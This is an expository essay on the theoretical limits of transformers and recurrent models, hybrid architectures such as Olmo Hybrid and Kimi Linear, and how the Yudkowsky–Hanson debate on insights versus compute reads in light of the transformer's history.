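Even if the classes differ, the limit applies to a model of fixed depth on texts of unlimited length. Two consecutive swaps combine into a single rearrangement, so a program can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, as in the parallel scan described earlier, and finish a million steps in 20 rounds. Alman and Yu cite a proof that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length can follow any system with a fixed number of states. Large language models often have 60 or more layers, enough for 20 rounds. In practice, the more important question may be whether training finds such a solution.

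Some linear recurrences can follow the cups in one layer. Gated DeltaNet multiplies its memory by *I* − 2β*kk*ᵀ at each step. If β is 1 and *k* is (1, −1)/√2, this matrix is

*I* − 2*kk*ᵀ = (0 1; 1 0)

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying by it swaps two columns of the memory, exactly like swapping two cups. Training can only bring β close to 1, so the swap is slightly imperfect, but the model needs no extra layers for a longer series. Mamba multiplies each entry of its memory separately, so it has no way of exchanging two of them. Mishra and colleagues note that linear state-space models with this restriction face the same limit as transformers.

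Merrill and colleagues chose a version of Gated DeltaNet that allows such swaps. The original version has β where theirs has 2β, so it can erase an entry but not reverse its sign. According to their paper, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all use β rather than 2β. The developers of those models would probably have made the same small change if they had wanted recurrence mainly for tracking states.

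Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve some problems that linear ones cannot. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) gives an example in which each point has at most one arrow leading out, and the task is to tell whether following the arrows from one point leads to another. The paper also shows that, under standard conjectures, nonlinear networks with this ability need a longer parallel running time than linear ones, by a factor of about log *n* for *n* tokens. Whether the added ability justifies the longer running time in practice is an open question.

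These results show a drawback of the 2017 design. Removing recurrence let developers train on all positions at once, but also removed the simplest way to carry a state forward. Doing all the work in a few parallel steps makes training fast, but it also limits state tracking because the model can't do thousands of steps in order.

### Writing the state down

A transformer can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. To find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, it can write the running result after each bit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each new word depends only on the previous word and the next bit, and attention can look up both. The written text works as a memory, and each token the model writes adds one sequential step.

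William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any system with a fixed number of states, including the five cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, then under some assumptions about the architecture, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

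These theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. But developers now train their leading models to reason at length before answering, so the strict limit on transformers matters much less than it did in 2022.

Keeping a state by writing it out takes a lot of computation and memory, though. A model with 7 billion parameters does about 14 billion operations for every token it writes, even if the token records only that a single bit flipped. Each token also adds to the store of keys and values. A recurrent layer makes the same update as it reads, without writing extra tokens.

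A recurrent model's fixed-size memory has no equally simple fix. The model can also write notes, but unlike a transformer, which stores every token, it may already have lost a detail by the time a question calls for it. It would have to read the prompt again, or predict during the first reading what a later question will be about.

### Lower bounds that depend on a conjecture

Some researchers argue that no design faster than attention could match it. Alman and Yu consider a list of *n* documents, each described by a row of zeros and ones that record which key words it contains. The task is to find the two most similar or two least similar documents. They prove that a transformer with one attention head can decide whether any pair is more or less similar than a given threshold. They also argue that no algorithm can find such pairs in "truly subquadratic" time, meaning time proportional to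 *n*^(2 − ε) for some fixed ε above zero. If they are right, Mamba and all other linear-time models must fail on long enough lists, whatever their parameters.

Their transformer is easiest to follow for a simpler problem, finding two documents that share no key words, which means their vectors are orthogonal (their dot product is zero). The attention head gives each pair of documents a weight proportional to *n*^(−3*s*), where *s* is the number of shared key words. It also includes a blank document, which always gets a weight of 1 before scaling and adds nothing to the output. If every pair shares a key word, almost all the weight goes to the blank, and with 1,000 documents and 20 key words the output is at most 0.00002. If some pair shares none, that pair also gets a weight of 1, and the output rises to at least 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A feed-forward layer can easily tell the two cases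 apart.

The claim about all faster algorithms depends on an unproved assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), under which Alman and Yu state their main theorems. SETH concerns a logic problem called *k*-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most *k* of the variables. SETH is the conjecture that, as *k* grows, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2^*n* assignments.

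SETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves *k*-SAT, for any fixed *k*, in time whose main factor is 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*). This eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every positive *c*, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore SETH too. A theorem that assumes SETH now supports no conclusion by itself.

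Alman and Yu's results could still hold if SETH is false, because they also derive them from the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture states that no truly subquadratic algorithm can find an orthogonal pair among *n* vectors of zeros and ones when their length is a large enough multiple of log *n*. SETH implies the conjecture, but nobody has shown the reverse.

The proof that connects them shows why. It splits the variables of a formula into two halves, each with 2^(*n*/2) possible assignments, and turns each half-assignment into a vector with a 0 for every condition the half-assignment satisfies and a 1 for every one it doesn't. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore give a fast one for *k*-SAT, but a fast algorithm for *k*-SAT gives no method for finding orthogonal vectors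 in an arbitrary list.

The 2021 EPFL lecture notes *Fine-Grained and Parameterized Complexity* had already warned that SETH might fail while the orthogonal vectors conjecture remained true. Results that assume only the conjecture are therefore safer. The table lists what each limit discussed here assumes.

| Claimed limit | Assumption | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed memory cannot copy arbitrarily long strings | None | Proved |
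| A fixed-depth transformer cannot track five shuffled cups without writing | TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | Conditional on an open conjecture |
| No truly subquadratic method finds similar documents | SETH or Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture | Conditional on the second assumption only |
| No truly subquadratic method approximates attention well | SETH, through the closest-pair problem | Lost as stated, probably recoverable |

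The last row refers to *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026), which came out a month before the refutation. It reduces finding the closest pair between two sets of vectors to approximating attention. Earlier researchers also linked closest-pair problems to the orthogonal vectors problem, so a version of the result under the weaker conjecture probably holds.

It is hard to say how much confidence the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture still deserves. SETH was a major piece of evidence for it, and other well-known conjectures of the same kind were also refuted that month. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) lists several that a new matrix algorithm refutes, and orthogonal vectors is not among them. But expert opinion can quickly turn out wrong. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch publishes notes from two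 years earlier in which he believed three hardness conjectures that have since failed.

A refutation might not help rival architectures much. The new algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, takes time proportional to *n*^1.9992 rather than the old algorithm's *n*². For a million numbers, that saves about 1% before any overhead. A similar improvement for orthogonal vectors would void Alman and Yu's theorem without making the task solvable by a linear-time model.

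The theorem also assumes that the vectors get longer as the list grows, so it does not rule out faster attention for vectors of fixed length. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, give a method for vectors of fixed length *d* that takes time proportional to about *n* to the power 2 − 2/(⌊*d*/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊*d*/2⌋ is half of *d* rounded down. For *d* = 2 or 3 this is nearly linear, but for the 64-entry keys of the original transformer the exponent is 1.94. With a million tokens, the method would be at most 2.3 times faster, and the logarithmic factors that the formula leaves out would probably cancel that gain. Huang and Chen also state a quadratic lower bound for vectors whose length grows without limit, based on orthogonal vectors instead of SETH.

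At the lengths that models handle today, time is probably not the main obstacle for recurrent models. Comparing all pairs among 10,000 documents with 20 key words each takes about a billion operations. A model with 7 billion parameters does 14 times as many on a single token, although it would have to learn to arrange them usefully. Remembering the documents is harder, and the counting argument applies here without any conjecture. Suppose a model reads *n* different documents and then has to say whether a new one is identical to any of them. If two different collections left the model in the same state, it would give the same answer for a document that belonged to only one of them, and would be wrong for one collection. It therefore needs a separate state for every possible collection. For a million documents with 40 key words, that takes at least 20 million bits, more than two of the Gated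 DeltaNet layers described above could hold.

### Models that combine attention and recurrence

Since each operation is good at what the other does badly, developers have tried combining them. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. To see roughly why, suppose a program stores a long list, swaps several pointers many times, and then prints the item that one of them points to. Recurrence can follow the pointers, and attention can fetch the item.

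One large experiment compared two models with about 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is a transformer in which a quarter of the layers attend to the whole text and the others use sliding-window attention, which looks back only 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers and replaces the others with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. The transformer therefore needed about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss and about twice as much to reach the same accuracy. The hybrid was worse at code after the main phase of training, scoring 17.1 against 19.6, but slightly ahead after a further phase on selected data. The later comparison is less controlled because the models' data and settings differed somewhat in that phase.

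The researchers then extended both models to handle longer texts and tested them on RULER, a set of tasks that involve finding and using information in a long prompt. The table gives the scores when both models used the same extension method.

| Length of text | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
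| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 |

Olmo 3, a transformer, scored higher than the hybrid at 4,000 tokens, but the hybrid scored higher on longer texts, where a model with recurrent layers might be expected to do worse. The likely explanation is Olmo 3's sliding window, which covers the whole text at 4,000 tokens and so gives every layer full attention. In longer texts, three quarters of its layers cannot attend to the beginning, while a recurrent layer can still retain something from it. The experiment therefore shows that recurrence complements full attention better than short-range attention does, but not that recurrence can replace full attention. With another method of extending its range, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, but Merrill and colleagues report no transformer trained with that method.

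*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) examines which predictions benefit from attention and which from recurrent layers. Its starting hypothesis is that attention helps with tokens that repeat or match earlier text, while recurrent layers help where the answer depends on the order of updates. This is more direct than comparing benchmark averages, which mix the two kinds of prediction.

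Companies have mostly given practical reasons for choosing hybrids. Merrill and colleagues calculate that, at 32,000 tokens, an attention layer in a common memory-saving form needs 128 mebibytes for its keys and values, while one of their Gated DeltaNet layers needs 1.05. Four attention layers therefore need 512 mebibytes, while three recurrent layers and one attention layer need 131, a saving of 74%. In October 2025, Moonshot AI reported a saving of up to 75% for Kimi Linear, which also has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The model generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. In Moonshot's tests, it scored higher than a full-attention model trained with the same recipe, so the memory saving did not seem to reduce quality.

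Alibaba's Qwen team used the same ratio in Qwen3-Next in September 2025 and kept Gated DeltaNet in Qwen 3.5 the following year. The team reported that Qwen3-Next had more than ten times the throughput of an earlier Qwen model on texts longer than 32,000 tokens, but much of that gain came from using about a tenth as many parameters per token. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, from 2025, used attention in only about 8% of its layers, and the rest were Mamba2 and feed-forward layers. NVIDIA reported that it ran up to three times as fast as transformers of similar size and accuracy.

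The Chinese company MiniMax, by contrast, moved away from linear attention. Its M1 model of June 2025 had seven layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. In October it released M2, which used full attention in every layer. The team said that its smaller hybrids had matched transformers on standard benchmarks, but that larger ones were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. It also found the software for linear attention less mature, for example at reusing stored results when many requests begin with the same text.

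MiniMax's experience is a reason not to rely on average scores from small models, including many of those compared in the previous section. It may be less relevant to current hybrids, because M1's linear attention let old memories fade at a fixed rate, while Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear adjust what they erase for each token. MiniMax also kept far fewer attention layers than Qwen or Moonshot, so the companies' disagreement is partly about how much attention a model needs.

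DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reduced the computation attention needs without adding recurrence. In its V3.2 model of late 2025, a small scoring network picks about 2,000 earlier tokens for each new one, and the main attention layers use only those. The model still stores something for every token, so it can retrieve details from any earlier token the scoring network picks. This saves arithmetic but not much memory, whereas a hybrid saves both, but most of its layers lose details from earlier tokens.

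## Few insights or accumulated compute and data: what the transformer shows

Both sides of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson can cite the transformer as evidence, even if they agree on every measurement. They disagree mainly about what to compare the transformer with and how to divide the credit between the idea and the hardware that ran it.

### What each side can claim

The case for few insights is that the move to the transformer in 2017 was a large step compared with everything after it, and its central idea was short. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, while four later refinements together made their transformer only 1.33 times as efficient. They describe algorithmic progress as punctuated, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

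The 72% figure overstates the transformer's share. It includes gains from attention and deep stacks of layers, which predate the 2017 team's work, because the LSTM in the comparison had neither. It is also based on the assumption that mixture of experts only doubles efficiency. If the gain is sevenfold, as Tian and colleagues found at large scale, the transformer's share falls to roughly 63%.

The case for accumulation starts with the fact that every part of the transformer's design had close precedents. Its gain over the LSTM reached a factor of hundreds only because compute budgets grew, recurrent models have since matched its average loss, and better data seems to have helped more than later changes to the model. But a combination of old parts can still be new, and the recurrent models that matched the transformer copied its blocks.

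Some of the disagreement comes from trying to split the credit between two things that increase each other's effect. The lines that Gundlach's team fitted give these reducible losses:

| Design | 10¹⁶ operations | 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Moving from a small LSTM to a large transformer cuts the loss from 3.36 to 0.78. The design accounts for 12% of the fall in log loss if we change it before adding compute, and 37% if we change it afterward. Compute accounts for most of the fall either way, although the LSTM's loss at 10²² is an extrapolation far beyond any model the team trained. Someone who favors insights could still reply that companies would not have bought the compute without a design that used it well.

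### How people have scored the debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn went through the debate looking for predictions that events had since tested, and judged each by which man's view would have left a believer more surprised. Yudkowsky won clearly on Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson admired and that modern AI systems do not use. Hanson won on the importance of compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's (p. 257).

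Hanson also won on two points that concern the transformer more directly. He expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as most technologies do, and improvements to one system to help others. Yudkowsky saw the variety of designs in 2008 and thought improvements would mostly stay with the project that made them. Most of the field now uses one architecture, so a better version of it can help with speech, images and text at many companies.

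1a3orn found it hard to call who was ahead on the number of insights. Hanson seemed to be ahead if the question is how much work progress takes, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Yudkowsky seemed to be ahead if "few insights" means that a simple design can do many things, but 1a3orn doubted that the text of the debate supports this reading. Few insights don't guarantee a simple design, since a few are enough to steer a rocket and rockets are still complicated.

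One commenter replied that the transformer's key idea was "super simple" and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using far more compute and in the engineering needed to run it. They offered to bet that within two or three years a model with very simple code would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency, and that at most two concrete insights would separate that model from GPT-3. This defends Yudkowsky well on insights, but the commenter concedes Hanson's point about compute.

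The bet would be hard to settle even now. It concerned systems like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho remarks that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-2 don't look very different as algorithms. Someone else has listed 15 techniques that DeepSeek-V3 and two related models used and that Gundlach's team did not test. Both descriptions are fair, because the number of insights depends on how large a change must be to qualify as one.

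In the same exchange, 1a3orn suggested that the dispute could also be read as being about whether people can tell a deep insight from a clever hack in advance. The transformer is some evidence that they can't, at least not reliably, since nothing in the 2017 paper predicts a general-purpose system that writes computer code.

Others have split the credit in much the same way. A second commenter thought Yudkowsky was clearly more right about very general architectures, and Hanson about compute, capital investment and large projects that sell their output. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has criticized Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster, argued in 2022 that Hanson's general emphasis on compute and content was closer to right. He found it hard to defend the idea that a team in a basement with mid-2000s computers and some deep new insights could have built an AI that took over the world. But he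 did not think Hanson had done well overall, because Hanson had praised Cyc and expected AI to need many specialized modules.

In 2021, Yudkowsky claimed GPT-3 as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, saying that its architecture was simpler and generalized more widely than even he had argued for. 1a3orn searched the debate for that argument and did not find it, though Yudkowsky did say there that a human-level AI would work across many domains.

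Yudkowsky has been more reluctant to call the transformer a big insight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects fairly gradual progress, asked him in September 2021 whether it was one. Yudkowsky answered that it was hard to deliver a verdict of history, then added "no", apparently in reply to a second question about whether adding attention to LSTMs had been a big insight. His own example of a big insight was the discovery of how to train deep networks without the signals inside them growing or shrinking out of control.

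Christiano objected that this was an accumulation of smaller inventions, such as residual connections, normalization and better starting values for the parameters. Yudkowsky granted that the history was complicated and that, with the possible exception of the transformer, these inventions had not given their inventors sudden large leads. Although he had expected about ten deep insights, he had trouble finding a clear one in the history of deep learning. He still expected that human-level AI would need at least one more, and perhaps two to four.

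The transformer was also awkward for Christiano, who had just said he would be surprised by a clever idea that helped more than quadrupling the compute. He read the 2017 translation results as a gain of 10 to 100 times and accepted that this counted against his view. He may have conceded too much, since the size of that gain depends heavily on which systems one compares.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the baseline

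People often quote a single rate for algorithmic progress, such as the compute needed for a given result halving every eight months. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Steven Byrnes, who expects intelligence to have a simple core, explains how such rates can mislead. Suppose the transformer is *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers adopt it in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. A researcher who uses the LSTM as the baseline will still record a further tenfold improvement in the algorithm by 2025, or 39% a year.

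Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their own fits. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant, because the team assumes that mixture of experts gives a fixed twofold efficiency gain.

The first number comes almost entirely from the difference between the two slopes. Training compute for notable models grows about 4.1 times a year, and the transformer's gain is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 0.28. If the LSTM's compute grows at that rate, the gain is multiplied by 4.1^0.28 each year, a 48% rise. If the transformer's compute grows at that rate instead, the exponent becomes 0.39 and the gain rises by 73% a year. The published figure is between these two rates.

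The zero is less certain. If the saving from mixture of experts grows with scale, as two groups have reported, these models would also show progress against ordinary transformers. And some progress since 2017 clearly does not depend on the LSTM baseline. Ho points to gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although both are transformers and took about the same amount of compute to train. Ho calculates that this is an improvement of two to five times a year, and a lot of it probably comes from better data.

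Ho, who led the study that produced the eight-month figure, now thinks that nearly all such estimates were misleading, because they treated gains from better data and from scaling up a few old ideas as a steady flow of new algorithms. His best guess is that all software progress combined raises efficiency tenfold each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and he does not see how the changes to the algorithm could explain that. He attributes much of the difference to data, including text written by other models. But he is wary of relying on one paper that extrapolates over five orders of magnitude.

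A commenter on Byrnes's article objected that the study by Ho's team included many models from after 2018, trained at different times with different budgets. If later models were no better than earlier ones at the same compute, the commenter argued, the statistics should have shown no progress. This is right in principle, but models trained later nearly always used more compute, so the data can hardly separate the effect of a later training date from the effect of more compute.

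The right baseline depends on the question. To judge how much credit the 2017 team deserves, we have to compare their design with what came before it. To forecast how fast a developer will improve, we should start from the design it already has, and the 63% is almost no use for that.

### One large step and about ten times since

Byrnes estimates that all changes to the core learning algorithm after the transformer, including architecture and optimizers, made training perhaps 10 times as efficient between 2018 and early 2026, a gain of about 30% a year. This excludes the gain from correcting the balance between parameters and data. He allows a factor of two or three for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach's team tested, and two for other tricks. He counts better data, longer texts and faster software separately, along with training methods such as reinforcement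 learning that add abilities instead of saving compute.

He checks this against nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from the learning algorithm and 2.5 from software optimization. He picked the factors so that they would multiply to 600, so the check shows little more than that his account is possible.

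Several commenters thought the estimate was too low, though Byrnes had already raised it from threefold to fivefold after earlier criticism. One credited Muon, a recent optimizer, with a factor of two alone. Mixture of experts is another reason to raise the estimate, since Byrnes's own factors multiply to about 20 with a sevenfold saving in place of two or three. That is still much smaller than the factor of hundreds or thousands that the fitted lines give for the switch from the LSTM, though much of that gain may come from the network around the attention layers.

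Byrnes cares about the total because it bears on takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He describes two schools of thought. On one view, people who know what they are trying to do in machine learning soon get close to the best result their data and hardware allow. On the other, many more improvements always remain, together worth orders of magnitude, and finding them takes thousands of person-years. If a large, well-funded field found only a factor of ten in eight years, the first view looks more plausible. In that case, if a very different kind of AI someday replaces language models, as Byrnes expects, it might go from discovery to nearly full strength before anyone else could react.

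He associates the first view with Christiano, who stated a strong version of it in 2018. Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could come close to the state of the art in three years if they had the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017.

Hanson expected progress to be slow and widely shared because AI would need thousands of small insights. Byrnes instead finds that these insights added up to little, and concludes that a project with the right big idea might not need them.

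The history of recurrent networks is a problem for Byrnes's argument. The LSTM was about twenty years old in 2017, so by his first view it should have been close to its limit. Yet later recurrent networks closed most of the gap with the transformer. Researchers also did not correct the balance between parameters and data until 2022. Byrnes says this took so long because the mistake mattered little in small models and the experiments needed to find it were expensive. This is plausible, but it means a field can be well below its limit for years without researchers knowing.

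Byrnes calls the analogy weak evidence and says he has never trained a language model. His case for a sudden takeoff depends more on his expectation that the future design will not get its abilities from training data and will need very little compute, and the transformer is not a precedent for either.

### Sending the chips or the paper back to 2008

Readers of 1a3orn's post also argued about whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a supply of H100 chips or from a copy of *Attention Is All You Need* with some later papers and documentation. One commenter thought the paper would have helped much more. In that commenter's view, researchers with a recipe for a small working language model such as GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, could have built one within a year. With only the chips, they would have needed many years to build anything like GPT-3, because designing experiments,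 writing code and interpreting results took more time than waiting for training runs to finish.

By rough arithmetic, the claim about GPT-J looks possible. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, could do about 10¹⁵ a second, so it would have needed nearly six months at full speed, and the American nuclear weapons laboratory that had it would have had to agree to its use. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken almost ten years on the same machine.

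The original translation model would have been much easier to train. A good graphics card of 2008 could do nearly 10¹² operations a second. Eight of them, running at a third of that speed, could have trained the base transformer in about two weeks, if its developers had managed to fit it into the cards' small memories.

For the transformer to work, though, the parcel would have to contain a decade of small results along with the big idea. The Adam optimizer, residual connections and layer normalization all date from 2014 to 2016, and without them a stack of attention layers might not have trained at all. Yudkowsky considered this knowledge about deep networks the real insight, while Christiano considered it an accumulation.

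The argument for the chips is that something like this happened in 2012. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, used already known methods, and 1a3orn attributes its success mainly to code that ran on GPUs. By one commenter's figures, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and about 2020, while the compute used in a large training run grew by a factor of more than 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 70% of the combined increase. Another commenter objected that the 44-fold figure comes from a single test and is weak evidence about algorithms in general.

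The paper would probably have brought good machine translation forward by several years. It would have done less for large language models, because those also needed faster chips. The chips would have made large models possible immediately, but someone would still have had to invent a design worth running on them.

### Whether someone would have found it anyway

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in August 2026 that more compute makes an invention like the transformer much more likely. When an idea's benefit grows with scale, a researcher with little compute can easily miss it, because careful tuning of an older method can hide a small advantage. With more compute, the idea outperforms the older method even when the researcher implements it badly. Forethought suggests that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, a very poor version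 might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but it would still be impossible to overlook.

The events of 2016 and 2017 fit this quite well, since two rival teams came within a step or so of a transformer block. *You could have invented transformers*, an essay on gwern.net, makes the stronger claim in its title that an ordinary reader could have invented the design. The essay builds the transformer from simpler networks by identifying what still goes wrong at each stage. One stage is MLP-Mixer, which lets every token influence every other but, unlike attention, uses the same mixing weights for every text. The steps seem natural, but MLP-Mixer dates from 2021, so nobody could have taken this route before 2017.

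A commenter on the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano took the opposite view, writing that nothing would have happened without the transformer. OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a large recurrent network, the result would have disappointed everyone, and the field would have settled on models with under 100 million parameters. Christiano replied that nobody can know this just from what happened, because people stopped working on recurrent networks once they had something better. He added that LSTMs with attention were already popular, and asked whether they were supposed to have vanished in this scenario too.

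Later results support Christiano's view, since recurrent models now work well at 70 times that size. They also weaken Forethought's example, which imagines a lead of 100 or 1,000 times over the classic LSTM. A field without transformers would probably not have kept that design until 2026. If it had moved on to deep stacks of simple recurrent layers, a badly built transformer might have shown no advantage in average loss, and researchers would have seen its promise only in its better recall of earlier text. Discovery would have been less certain than Forethought suggests, but the delay would also have mattered less.

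Governments have considered limiting the size of training runs, and critics reply that better algorithms would soon make such a limit useless. Forethought concludes that if most gains from better algorithms depend on growing compute, the limit would stay effective for longer than the critics think. It also concludes that a plan that let compute grow while holding back new algorithms would probably fail, because the growth would make the algorithms easier to find.

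It is less clear what would happen if compute stayed fixed while AI systems took over the research. Past progress would have been slower without growing compute, which suggests that AI-run research would slow down too. But each increase in scale may also open up ideas that nobody could have recognized earlier, and if compute stopped growing at a very large scale, many of those ideas might remain to be found. Forethought does not claim to know which effect is stronger. Ho also leaves the question open in his essay for Epoch AI, calling the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive and the evidence for it shaky.

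### A small group with little compute

The transformer supports part of Yudkowsky's case in his debate with Hanson over whether a small project could overtake everyone else. Eight people found a better design before the rest of the field did, and needed only one machine to train each model. Christiano named AlexNet and the transformer as big wins by groups small compared with the field, but he expected such wins to become smaller as more money and people came in.

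But the published ideas most benefited companies that already had a lot of chips, not the eight. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone with a compute budget of about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would bring over ten years at the pace of Moore's law. For the largest developers, they estimate a gain in the thousands.

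They also raise the possibility that some ideas make small models worse and large ones better. A small group would test such an idea, see it fail and drop it. The speech experiments by Droppo and Elibol come close to an example, since the LSTM outperformed the transformer at the smallest sizes.

Secrecy would not have changed this much. If the 2017 team had left Google and told nobody about the transformer, they could have trained a language model with 10¹⁹ operations that, by the fitted lines, matched an LSTM trained with about 220 times as many, or 2.2 × 10²¹. This would have been an impressive lead over other small groups. But that same year DeepMind used more than 10²³ operations on AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. A company willing to use that much compute on language could have matched the team's model with an LSTM.

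The same lines give a rough idea of what Yudkowsky's basement team could have done in 2008 with the transformer and one good graphics card. A year of training at a third of the card's top speed is about 10¹⁹ operations. The model would have had a perplexity of about 29 on web text, compared with about 56 for an LSTM trained on the same card. That is a large improvement for a single idea, but the model would still have been weaker than GPT-2.
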